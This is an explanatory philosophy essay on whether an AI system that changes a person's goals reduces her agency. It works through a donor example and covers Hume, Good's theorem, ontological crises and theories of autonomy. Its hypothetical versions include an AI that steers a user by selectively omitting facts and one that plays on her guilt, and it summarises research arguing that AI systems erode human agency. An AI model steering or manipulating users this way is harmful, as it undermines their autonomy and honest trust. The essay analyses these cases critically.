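# Does learning the truth from an AI reduce a person's agency?

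## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

People who ask AI systems for facts or advice may come away with truer beliefs and different goals. Philosophers and writers on AI safety disagree about whether these people have lost anything. Some regard any change of goals that an AI system causes as a loss of human agency. Others argue that learning a truth takes nothing away from anyone. A third group thinks the harm, if any, lies in how the system brought about the change.

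Suppose Mara gives 30 euros a month to her town's animal shelter. One evening she talks to an AI system about her giving. The next day she stops the payment and sends the money to a charity that campaigns for farmed hens. This could have happened in at least four ways.

1. Mara asked what her money achieves, and the system answered with an accurate report: how many animals the shelter takes in, what it spends on each, and what the same sum does at other animal charities. The report included what speaks for the shelter.
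2. The system said only true things, but it chose them so that she would switch. It described how caged hens live and left out that the shelter depends on small donors like her.
3. The system worked on her guilt. It kept returning to the hens that suffered while she paid for the comfort of well-fed dogs, until stopping the payment was the only way to feel better.
4. The system gave her a moral argument about comparing the suffering of different species. Mara could not follow it. She supposed that the system knew better and took its word.

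The case is plausible. In experiments summarised in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than humans on matters including donations to charity.

Mara wanted to support the shelter because she believed that it helped animals, so supporting the shelter was an instrumental goal and helping animals was her final goal. The accurate report could change the instrumental goal without changing the final one. Followers of David Hume think that information should never do more than this. As Oxford University Press (2015) summarised their view, learning about the world may show people how to satisfy their desires but should not change those desires. The moral argument in version 4 could also affect Mara's final goals, because it is about whose suffering she should care about, and how much.

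### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to form goals and act on them effectively. Mara exercises it when she decides to help hens, finds an organisation that does so and gets her money there. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, defined agency in nearly the same way, as "being able to take effective means to your ends", in his keynote lecture for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) say it requires two abilities: predicting correctly what one's actions will lead to, and making changes in the world. By that measure, the accurate report increases Mara's agency, since she now predicts better what 30 euros will do. This is a little awkward for Mitelut and colleagues, who are among the strongest proponents of the worry that AI reduces human agency.

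A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when the goals she acts on and the beliefs behind them are her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are independent and authentic, with freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. Philosophers have long disputed whether a desire's authenticity depends on the person's reflection, her history or her responsiveness to reasons. A person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy with regard to one motive, as with a smoker who runs her own life but cannot stop smoking. The question about Mara is of this local kind, since nobody supposes that one conversation about donations has left her unable to govern herself.

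A person can have agency without much autonomy, or autonomy without much agency. Suppose that the system in version 3, after working on Mara's guilt, finds the hen charity with the best record, sets up the payment and works out the tax relief. She now pursues her new goal more effectively than she pursued the old one, so if results are the measure, her agency has grown. But she has the goal because the system stirred up her guilt to give it to her, and there is a good case that it is not her own. Conversely, before the conversation Mara may have cared about animals on her own account but been able to do little for them, because she had no idea which of several hundred charities did any good.

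Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, treats both conditions as dangers that AI makes worse. People who face ever more complicated choices without help become ineffective, while people who let automated systems frame their choices slide into what he calls "autocomplete for life". He writes that "agency without autonomy is empty, and autonomy without agency is impotent", and adds that lacking either one tends to erode the other. Version 4 suggests how. If Mara takes the system's word about what matters for years, rather than just once, she may lose the ability to form her own goals, which is part of agency. A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an online essay on free will and advanced AI, raised the same objection: people who defer to an AI may stop developing and keeping their skills.

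Much of the literature uses "agency" to mean both agency and autonomy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes him into wanting as many paperclips as possible. If he then carried out a clever plan for making them, he would still be an agent in one technical sense, because his ends would be easier to predict than his means, but he would have lost agency in the ordinary sense. If we use separate words for the two, he keeps his agency but loses his autonomy. Whether a truth from an AI reduces agency is therefore often a question about autonomy, and anyone who judges Mara's case has to check for both.

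Agency can also be individual or collective. A reader's comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, separates agency over one's own life from the question of which humans, if any, control the biggest decisions in society. Mitelut and colleagues mostly mean humanity's collective control, while Mara's case concerns one person and her own goals. An answer for her does not settle the collective question, since a society could lose control of its future even if each member reasoned well about charities.

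### Persuasion, deference and normative superiority

Persuasion is communication that aims at a particular change in someone's beliefs, goals or choices. In version 1 the system aims only to answer Mara's question, so it has not persuaded her, even though she changed her mind. The system that selects its truths and the system that uses her guilt both persuade, because both aim to make her switch. Selecting what to tell people by what it will make them want or do is called steering. Whether steering is always wrong is an open question.

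Deference is adopting a judgement because another person or system holds it, without grasping the reasons. The speaker persuades and the listener defers, so either can happen without the other. Mara could defer to a system that merely stated its view when she asked, without trying to persuade her. Version 1 also involves some trust, because Mara has not counted the dogs and takes the figures on the system's word. But she can see for herself how the figures bear on her decision, whereas in version 4 she takes the decision itself on trust.

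Normative superiority is being better than another at judging what is worth wanting or doing. It differs from knowing more facts, since a system could know every shelter's accounts and still be a poor judge of how a dog's comfort weighs against a hen's pain. Being a better judge also does not give a system higher moral status. The idea that machines might come to have normative superiority is less exotic than the term suggests. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* remarks that humans do rather poorly by the standards they want machines to meet. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a guest of Forethought, goes much further and argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Accepting that a system has normative superiority does not commit anyone to that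 view. Even if the system in version 4 is the better judge, it remains open whether Mara should take its word, and what she loses if she does.

People who build tests for AI assistants already have to take a position on these questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support human agency, deducts 3 points if an assistant uses subtle tactics, such as unsolicited counterarguments, to steer a user away from a value she has stated. Under a separate heading, it deducts 7 points if the assistant doesn't point out a factual error, and 10 if the assistant repeats the error as fact. Suppose Mara writes that loyalty to her shelter matters to her because the shelter never puts down a healthy animal, when in fact it does. An assistant that says nothing about the error loses points, but one that corrects her may well move her away from the value she stated. The two rules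 are consistent only if correcting someone differs from steering her even when both have the same effect, and the dispute is about whether that difference is real.

### The dispute in three steps

1. The worry: Mara had a goal, and an AI system changed it. People whose goals AI systems change lose control over what they pursue. That is a loss of agency, even if the systems say nothing false and force nobody.
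2. The deterministic objection: Mara's picture of the world had already fixed her goals before the conversation. A truth from an AI system improves the picture, and her goals follow from it as they always did. So she loses no agency.
3. The reply: It is indeed no loss to Mara that an AI system knows better than she does what matters. The loss lies in persuasion, in the system's moving her towards a particular goal.

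*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, by Mitelut and colleagues, develops this worry most fully. It argues that AI systems built to carry out human intentions will tend to change those intentions, because reducing people's agency eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy them. The paper's simulations, also described in a forum summary, are meant to show that this needs no lies or threats. A simulated human repeatedly chooses among four actions that would yield equal reward in the long run, while the value of each action drifts at random. A simulated AI works out the best action and nudges its value, in one run with a two-hundredth of the force of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the human increasingly chooses a single action. The human also collects far more reward than without the AI, and so does better by one measure of effectiveness.

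The simulation shows that a weak but steady influence can narrow what someone chooses. It shows little about learning, because the AI directly changes the value of the options and the simulated human never hears a reason or weighs a fact. The model therefore cannot represent the difference between Mara reading an accurate report and the system using her guilt to influence her, and a critic of the worry will say that the question is about this difference.

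Defenders of the objection deny the premise that a person loses control when an outside influence changes her goals. They say Mara never had the kind of control this premise assumes, because outside influences shaped her goals from the start. Byrnes provides much of the support for this position by pointing out that even plain true facts can change what a person wants, and that people's deepest desires come from their environment and biology. But he doubts there is any principled line between good counsel and manipulation that engineers could build into an advanced AI, and he finds that alarming.

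*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* addresses the objection more directly. It likens a superintelligence to the laws of physics. In either case, a person's actions may be determined or foreseen, but that alone does not take away her agency over them. The essay makes an exception for a rewritten brain, whose decisions do not count as the original person's. Some philosophers also start from the premise that a person's goals have causes, but conclude that nobody governs herself at all, so the step from "my goals have causes" to "I have lost nothing" needs an argument.

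Those who give the reply answer the worry by denying that every change of goals is a loss, whatever caused it, and answer the objection by denying that influences are all alike just because they are all causes. They could agree with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) that everything people do responds to circumstances beyond their control, but some influences make "a mockery of our authority to determine our own actions". The same entry reports that philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are standard examples of such influences, but disagree about why.

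In its general form, the worry implies that Mara loses agency in all four versions. The objection implies that she loses none in versions 1 and 2, where she heard only truths, and its defenders then have to say whether the same reasoning excuses the guilt. The reply implies no loss in version 1, but its implications for the other three depend on what "persuasion" means.

### Two meanings of "persuasion"

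Recent work on AI uses the word "persuasion" in incompatible ways. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for an open appeal to someone's capacity for conscious deliberation, and contrasts it with manipulation, which covertly subverts her decision-making. If the reply used the word this way, it would mean that only honest argument reduces agency, which nobody can intend. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover both rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the hearer's scrutiny, and manipulation, which gets around her capacity to reason or belittles it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent.

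The definition of persuasion as communication with a particular aim is also broad, and if we read it broadly, the reply covers too many cases. It implies that a friend who cares about hens and openly argues the case to Mara would be taking away some of her agency. Koralus rejects this for conversations that go well, holding that in a joint inquiry one person's questions may change the other's views and those views remain her own.

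The obvious repair, to say that only manipulation reduces agency, settles some cases but not others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts often distinguish influencing people without their full awareness or understanding from using honest, rational arguments so that they authentically endorse their resulting beliefs. By that distinction, playing on Mara's guilt is fairly clearly manipulation. The selected truths of version 2 are harder to classify. Mara can check every statement and may endorse the result on reflection, but she does not know what the system left out or why. Definitions of manipulation differ on such cases, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* acknowledges that current frameworks do not reliably separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation by AI agents.

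In version 4, the system only stated its view and Mara deferred, so it did not persuade her in either sense of the word. The reply as it stands then implies that she lost no agency, although she now acts on a goal that she could not defend to anyone who asked. A defender of the reply can accept that result, or can count deference as a second way of losing agency, alongside persuasion. The second option makes the reply's opening concession harder to maintain, because people have most reason to defer to an AI system that really does know better.

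## How do our goals depend on what we believe about the world?

The deterministic objection works only if people's goals depend on their beliefs about the world, so that their goals change when those beliefs change. If this is true of only some goals, the objection applies to only part of Mara's case.

### Goals that serve other goals

The premise is easiest to defend for instrumental goals. The classic defence is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume thought a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, could be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve her end. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious stops longing for it once you convince him that he is mistaken. Hume assumed that another person could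 do the convincing, and he saw no loss in it.

But Hume thought that learning what leads to what moves people only if they already care about one of the things involved, so the belief does not itself produce the longing. Two people with the same picture of the world could therefore want different things, and Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. So the objection, as first stated, is too strong. At most, Mara's picture of the world and her final goals together fixed her instrumental goals.

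Suppose that Mara wants to help as many animals as she can, and counts a hen and a dog equally. She believes that a year's donations to the shelter will help ten animals if it is well run and none if it is not, and she is 80 per cent confident that it is well run. The same donations to the hen charity would certainly help six. The expected utility of each option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 for the shelter and 6 for the hen charity, so she supports the shelter. Then she reads an accurate report on the shelter's management, and her confidence falls to 50 per cent. The shelter's expected utility is now 5, so she switches to the hen charity.

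Only one of Mara's probabilities has changed. She still wants to help as many animals as she can, and anyone who knew this and her probabilities could have predicted the switch, so she doesn't seem to have lost anything.

### Is it always better to know?

She also had reason to want the information. Suppose that before choosing, she could find out for certain, at no cost, whether the shelter is well run. With probability 0.8 she would learn that it is, and would help ten animals there. With probability 0.2 she would learn that it is not, and would help six hens instead. The expected number of animals she would help is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, compared with 8 if she chose without finding out.

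The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone with fixed goals. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Write u(j, i) for the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. Someone who chooses now can expect

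max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(j, i).

Someone who first learns which of several results Eₖ has occurred can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(j, i)].

In the first line, the person picks one act and keeps it whatever the facts turn out to be. In the second, she picks the best act given what she learns. She could still pick the same act every time, so she cannot do worse on average, and she does better unless one act is best whatever she learns.

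Good's theorem makes it reasonable for Mara to read the report on the shelter, but it doesn't guarantee that each truth she learns will bring her closer to what she wants, because it concerns only the average result. Suppose that the report can come out in only two ways. With probability 0.6 it shows that the shelter is well run, and with probability 0.4 it leaves Mara 50 per cent confident that it is. Reading the report is worthwhile, since she can then expect to help 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 animals, rather than 8. But there is a one in five chance (0.4 × 0.5) that an accurate report will lead her to leave a well-run shelter, in which case four fewer animals get help.

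The proof also assumes that the person's goals stay the same, and that learning costs nothing and does not change what the options are worth. She must revise her probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, and nobody else can have arranged the options in response to whether she looks. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes what happens when some of these assumptions fail. A reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense has good reason not to read a plot summary first. Wheeler reports a received view among Bayesians that supposed exceptions to Good's theorem really involve a hidden cost of learning, and the spoiled novel seems to fit that description well.

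Another of the counterexamples is harder to explain away. A reliable predictor has put 1 dollar in a black box if she predicted that you would look out of the window, and 2 dollars in a white box if she predicted that you would not. The other box is empty, and you think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and can expect 1 dollar. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box. But looking does not move the money, so before you look, you can expect only 50 cents from that plan. This calculation assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about. You are better off not looking, even though looking is free, because the predictor filled the boxes according to whether she expected you to look. Good's proof assumes that the source of information does not take into account what the chooser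 will do, which may not be true of an AI system that talks to Mara about her donations.

For the deterministic objection, though, the most important assumption is that the person's goals stay fixed. Good's theorem measures the result of learning by what she wanted beforehand. If the information also changes what she wants for its own sake, the proof does not settle whether to measure the result by her old goals or her new ones.

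### When the thing valued is not what it seemed

A follower of Hume will argue that learning facts gives us new basic goals less often than it seems to. Suppose Mara reads about how caged hens live and comes to care about hens for their own sake. Perhaps she had always cared about creatures that suffer, and only learned that hens are among them. Hume thought that calm desires such as benevolence are easy to mistake for conclusions of reason because they produce so little emotion. This explanation is surely right in many cases. But we can invent a deeper goal afterward to account for any change of heart, so the explanation is useful only if there is independent evidence that Mara already had the deeper goal.

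Some final goals depend more obviously on beliefs. Suppose Mara has grown fond of Otto, an old dog at the shelter, and wants him to do well for his own sake. If Otto died two years ago and the shelter has kept sending her cheerful letters by mistake, learning the truth will end her goal, even though she never held it as a means to anything else. This is Hume's other kind of unreasonable passion, one founded on a belief in something that does not exist.

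A person may discover that the world does not contain the kind of things she values. Writers on AI call this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an artificial agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If they then replace the agent's classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would then no longer refer to anything.

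In de Blanc's simpler worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc wrote a program that searches for a translation between the two models that lets each stand in for the other in predicting where a move will lead and what the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the right-hand end of the long corridor to that of the short one, so the agent should still go to the end. De Blanc found this answer intuitive, but he allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stop one square short.

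That concession bears on the premise. While the agent believed the corridor had four squares, "the last square" and "the fourth square" meant the same place, so its goal didn't have to specify which one it wanted. After the discovery they are different places, and the agent needs a rule for carrying its goal over, which no further fact about corridors can supply. Mara may be in the same position. While she thought only about dogs, "helping creatures that suffer" and "helping creatures one can befriend" called for the same donation. Once she learns about hens, they call for different donations, and what she has learned doesn't determine which of the two she cared about.

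People seem to cope without much trouble when they learn that the world is not what they thought. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, which doesn't include coins. Humans who learn particle physics do not crash. Dai thinks this is because they keep their everyday picture of the world and their values, and use physics only for special purposes. So a person can hold a new belief for years without it changing their final goals. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example, since the believer's motives may suddenly make no sense and have to be rebuilt. Dai doubts that this counts as an ontological crisis, or at least that it is a severe one, because a world with people and matter but no gods is not very different from the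 believer's old one. Either way, the example shows that one belief can support many goals, though not that people must lose those goals when they lose the belief. One commenter on Dai's essay described being depressed for about two weeks after giving up the idea that the universe has a meaning, and then caring about things much as before.

### Experiences that change what someone values

The philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in a kind of knowledge that nobody can pass on by stating facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience, such as falling in love for the first time, teaches people what something is like, which they could not have known without going through it. It also changes their core preferences or life goals.

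In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asked her audience to imagine having one chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely treated farm animals. All your friends and relations have already done it, and they tell you that it is the best thing ever. Even if they are sincere, they are judging by preferences they acquired by becoming vampires, while you have to decide by the ones you have now. Paul thinks choices such as having a first child raise the same difficulty. As quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she concludes that nobody can rationally decide to have a child by imagining what it would be like and assigning values to the results, but she does not rule out deciding rationally in some other way. According to *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she recommends asking instead whether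 one values finding out. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, replies that such cases pose no difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice.

Even if Chang is right about rational choice, Paul's cases are still examples of final goals changing. It is much less clear that they change because of what the person has come to know. A new parent has learned what it is like to have a child, but has also been short of sleep for months and become attached to a particular baby, and any of this might account for the new priorities. An AI system also could not bring about the change by telling the truth. It could accurately inform Mara that most people who spend a month at a sanctuary for rescued hens care far more about hens afterwards. She would then have a true belief about her future goals, but she might keep her present ones exactly as they are.

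### Are desires beliefs about what is good?

If wanting something for its own sake always went along with believing it good, evidence about what is good would change Mara's final goals the same way the report on the shelter changed her instrumental one. David Lewis, who sided with Hume, argued in *Desire as belief* (1988) that a rational person's desires cannot work this way.

David Lewis argued against the thesis that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good, with desire and belief both measured from 0 to 1. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) restates his argument. Suppose that the thesis holds both before and after a person learns something, and that learning that A is true never changes how much she desires A, an assumption known as invariance. Then her probability for "A is good" must be the same whether or not she takes A to be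 true, but ordinary learning does not preserve this independence.

For example, suppose Mara gives "the hen charity's campaign will succeed" a probability of 0.5 and "success would be good" a probability of 0.6, and regards the two claims as unrelated. A friend she trusts then tells her that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, which had probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so her probability that success would be good rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. But it rules out no case in which the campaign succeeds, so her probability that success would be good, on the supposition that the campaign succeeds, is still 0.6. According to the thesis, she now desires success to degree 0.75 but would desire it to degree 0.6 if she learned that it had happened, which violates Invariance.

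The main reply is to give up invariance. Bradley and List point out that the contradiction arises only where the truth of A is correlated with its being good, and that in those cases we should expect someone's desire for A to change when she learns that A is true. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) adds that invariance conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. Jeffrey's measure of desirability is usually understood as how welcome a piece of news would be, and something a person is already certain of is no news to her. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, instead accept Lewis's result but observe that it requires "A is good" to mean the same thing whatever the person's state of mind. If what is good depends partly on her attitudes, the proof fails. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy a victory to be worth having. Campbell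 (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, wrote that Lewis's critics generally accept his argument as sound and dispute only its implications, which is true of Hájek and Pettit but not of Bradley and List.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a more natural thesis, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. He argued that it is consistent with decision theory and that both Hume's followers and his opponents should accept it. It also shows how much the earlier calculation took for granted. Suppose Mara thinks a hen's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a dog's or only a tenth as much. Helping a hen is then worth 0.55 times as much as helping a dog, so six hens count as 3.3 dogs. Even after the bad report, the shelter has the higher expected value, 5 to 3.3. To switch, she would have to be at least 81 per cent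 sure that hens matter as much as dogs, and figures about the shelter will not make her more sure of that.

Lewis's argument therefore does not rule out that final goals follow beliefs about what is good, but this does not show that they actually do. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* treats the thesis as a requirement on rational people, since ordinary people often want what they do not think good. It also notes that "good" may mean "would satisfy my considered desires", in which case Mara's desires come first and her belief only describes them. Nor is a belief about what is good obviously part of a picture of the world in the sense the objection needs. In the model that Bradley and List construct to answer Lewis, learning purely factual claims does not change a person's purely evaluative beliefs. If Mara's mind worked like that, an accurate report could change where she gives but not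 the goal she gives for. Only something like the moral argument in version 4 could change that goal.

### What a fully informed person would want

A defender of the objection might fall back on a claim about which goals are good for Mara, leaving open how her goals actually work. Full-information accounts of a person's good make this kind of claim. In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of her, free of errors in reasoning, would want her actual self to want. In one of his examples, a dehydrated traveller with an upset stomach craves milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and his better informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

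Even if an account of this kind is right, a single truth can lead Mara away from the goals she would have if she knew everything. The report on the shelter did this if the shelter is in fact well run, because a fully informed Mara would have stayed. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers a similar standard, under which an AI gives good counsel if it moves people towards what they would conclude for themselves with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulates them if it moves them away. He thinks this standard is worth considering, but has no idea how to train an AI to care about it.

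Some philosophers also doubt that the fully informed person makes sense as an authority. David Sobel objected in 1994 that she would have to know firsthand what each of the lives open to her is like, and that nobody can hold all this knowledge together. For example, part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be having no experience of anything else, and someone who has sampled every other life cannot know that firsthand. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that anyone who had absorbed so much would probably have a different character and different concerns, so it is unclear why Mara should treat that person's wishes as the measure of her own good. These objections hardly apply to the traveller, who is missing one fact about his stomach, but they matter for choices between whole ways of life, as Paul's cases do.

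### How much of the premise is established?

Our instrumental goals depend on our beliefs, but only in combination with what we already want for its own sake. This is enough to support the simple reading of version 1, in which Mara learns how effective her money is and moves it elsewhere.

The premise is only half true when a person's final goal is directed at something they have a mistaken idea of. Learning the truth about Otto ends Mara's wish that he should do well, but it does not determine whether she will now care about another dog, the shelter, or nothing there at all. Similarly, the length of the corridor did not determine where de Blanc's agent should stand.

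The evidence supports a weaker claim about the most basic final goals, such as caring whether animals suffer. Experiences certainly change these goals, and beliefs can too, but something can change a goal without being what the goal is based on. None of the arguments here shows that a more accurate picture of the world must favor one set of basic goals over another. So when a conversation with an AI system changes what Mara cares about most, a defender of the objection cannot simply say that her goals followed from her beliefs as they always did. The defender also has to show that the new goals are hers, and that may depend on how she came to have them.

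## When is a belief or a goal a person's own?

Choice can't be what makes a belief Mara's own, because she doesn't decide what to believe in the way she might decide to cancel a payment. When she reads how many animals the shelter takes in, the report either convinces her or it doesn't. Choice may still be what makes a goal her own.

### Control over beliefs

Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can choose their beliefs. In 1988 William Alston challenged its defenders to try it. If someone offers you a fortune to believe, starting now, that the United States is still a British colony, you can say you believe it, and perhaps act as if you did, but the money will not make you believe it.

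Hume thought that people cannot believe things at will because of how human minds happen to work. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* explains that, in his view, beliefs do not respond to the will, much as hiccups do not. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that believing at will is impossible in principle. To believe something is to believe that it is true. If Mara could believe at will that the shelter is well run, she could believe it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. She would then also know that her conviction had nothing to do with the state of the shelter, and it is hard to see how she could still regard it as a belief.

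Some philosophers disagree. *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) discusses self-fulfilling beliefs, whose truth depends on someone's holding them. For example, a nervous speaker might do well only if she believes she will, and perhaps she can simply adopt that belief. Salmieri and Bayer (2013), in *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, object that Alston wrongly assumes that choosing a belief means assenting to a particular proposition. If they are right, we may choose how to think about a question without choosing the answer. Neither point helps Mara choose what to believe about the shelter, whose management does not depend on her opinion.

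Even if a person doesn't choose her beliefs, they don't necessarily just happen to her. In *Evidentialism*, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee describe someone who sees that the lights are on and can't help believing it. The belief is involuntary but clearly justified. If a belief can be justified without being chosen, we can also ask whether it is the person's own without assuming she chose it.

People have two kinds of control over their beliefs. First, their beliefs respond to evidence. Mara thinks the shelter is well run because of what she has read, and she would think otherwise if the accounts showed that money was missing. Second, people control their beliefs indirectly through inquiry. Mara can decide what to look into, whom to ask and when to stop, but not what she will find.

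In version 1, where the system gives an accurate report, Mara has both. In version 2, where it selects which truths to tell her, she responds sensibly to the evidence she has, but the system has taken over part of the inquiry without telling her. She could consult someone else, but she has no reason to think she needs to. In version 3, her guilt threatens responsiveness itself, because hearing something good about the shelter might not have eased it. In version 4, her belief responds to evidence about the system's reliability, not to the moral argument.

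Mara can depend on other people and still have epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs. She knows her own date of birth only because other people told her. If she believed only what she had checked herself, she would know almost nothing about animal charities, and her goals would be no more her own. A more sensible ideal than self-sufficiency is to manage one's dependence well, which means having some reason to trust a source and being able to notice when that trust is misplaced. By that standard, relying on an AI system for figures is no worse in principle than relying on an accountant. It becomes a problem when Mara cannot tell which kinds of question the system answers well.

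### Endorsing one's motives

Instrumental goals rest on beliefs, so responsiveness to evidence explains how they can be Mara's own. Final goals are harder to explain this way, because philosophers disagree about whether any evidence bears on them. Many have therefore tried to explain ownership by a person's attitude to her own motives.

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. People have desires about their desires. When someone wants a particular desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He explains its importance with three addicts who cannot resist a drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a force he does not accept as his own. The wanton addict does not care which desire wins. The willing addict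 is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely, although he could not have refrained. The theory explains how one of a person's own desires can be foreign to him, and it does not require any of his desires to be uncaused.

On Frankfurt's account, it also makes no difference to whether a desire is a person's own who caused it. Suppose someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Frankfurt thinks that person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who each flick a separate switch for the same light are both fully responsible for its going on. So an AI system could be fully responsible for Mara's new goal without making the goal any less hers.

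Many philosophers find Frankfurt's account too permissive. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their lives, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. He also asks where these volitions get their authority, since they are only further desires, and a person may care as little about them as the wanton addict cares about his cravings. Requiring a third-order desire to back up the second raises the same question again. Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment leaves no further question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. But neither reply rules out the citizens of *Brave New World*, because they are neither undecided nor restless.

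Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory in the 1970s, added a condition of procedural independence, which requires that manipulation, deception and similar influences not shape a person's reflection on her desires. He later put more weight on the capacity to reflect on one's desires and change them than on approving of them. Procedural independence deals with *Brave New World*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an account is incomplete if it merely stipulates that some influences interfere with a person's thinking, without explaining why those influences threaten self-government and others do not. This matters for Mara because the dispute is about whether selecting truths counts as interference.

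### Acting on one's values

Watson's own theory, from his 1975 essay *Free Agency*, replaces higher-order desires with values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without valuing it, because he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's values are roughly the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. She acts freely when she can put them into practice. Watson thinks this answers the question about authority, because nobody can step back from all her values at once and still have a point of view from which to judge them.

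On Watson's theory, guilt does not always reflect a person's values. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage long after they stop seeing any reason to stay. They may describe the guilt in moral terms, but it does not express what they now value. Watson also notes that a desire can influence someone's judgement for as long as it lasts. In version 3, while the system is working on her, Mara might sincerely say that the hens come first, then deny it a week later. By Watson's standard, what she would say when calm is better evidence of her values.

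Watson concedes in a footnote that the objection about indoctrination applies to his theory too, since conditioning can instil values as well as desires. Another objection is that a decision can be a person's own even when it goes against their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but cannot recognise herself in doing it. If she keeps the child, it would be odd to say that the decision was not really hers.

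### How the goal arose

If a person can be conditioned to endorse and value anything, we cannot tell from her present attitudes whether her goals are her own, so we have to ask how she acquired them. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In his later version, she must not feel alienated from the desire when she reflects on how it arose. Being alienated from a desire means disowning it, not just wishing it were weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the conditions she reflects under must not effectively prevent reflection. Otherwise, desires implanted by brainwashing could pass Christman's test if the brainwasher also made his victims content to have been brainwashed.

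To apply the test, we could tell Mara how she came to switch. If she switched after the accurate report, she would have little to object to. But suppose she learns that the system in version 2 didn't mention the small donors because it wanted her to leave. She might disown her new goal and go back to the shelter, or she might be annoyed and still prefer the hens. Christman's test therefore gives different results for the same act of steering, depending on her temperament. A defender can say that the results should differ, because the question is whether the goal is Mara's, and two people may relate differently to goals with the same history. But this dependence on temperament makes the test a poor guide to what the system did wrong.

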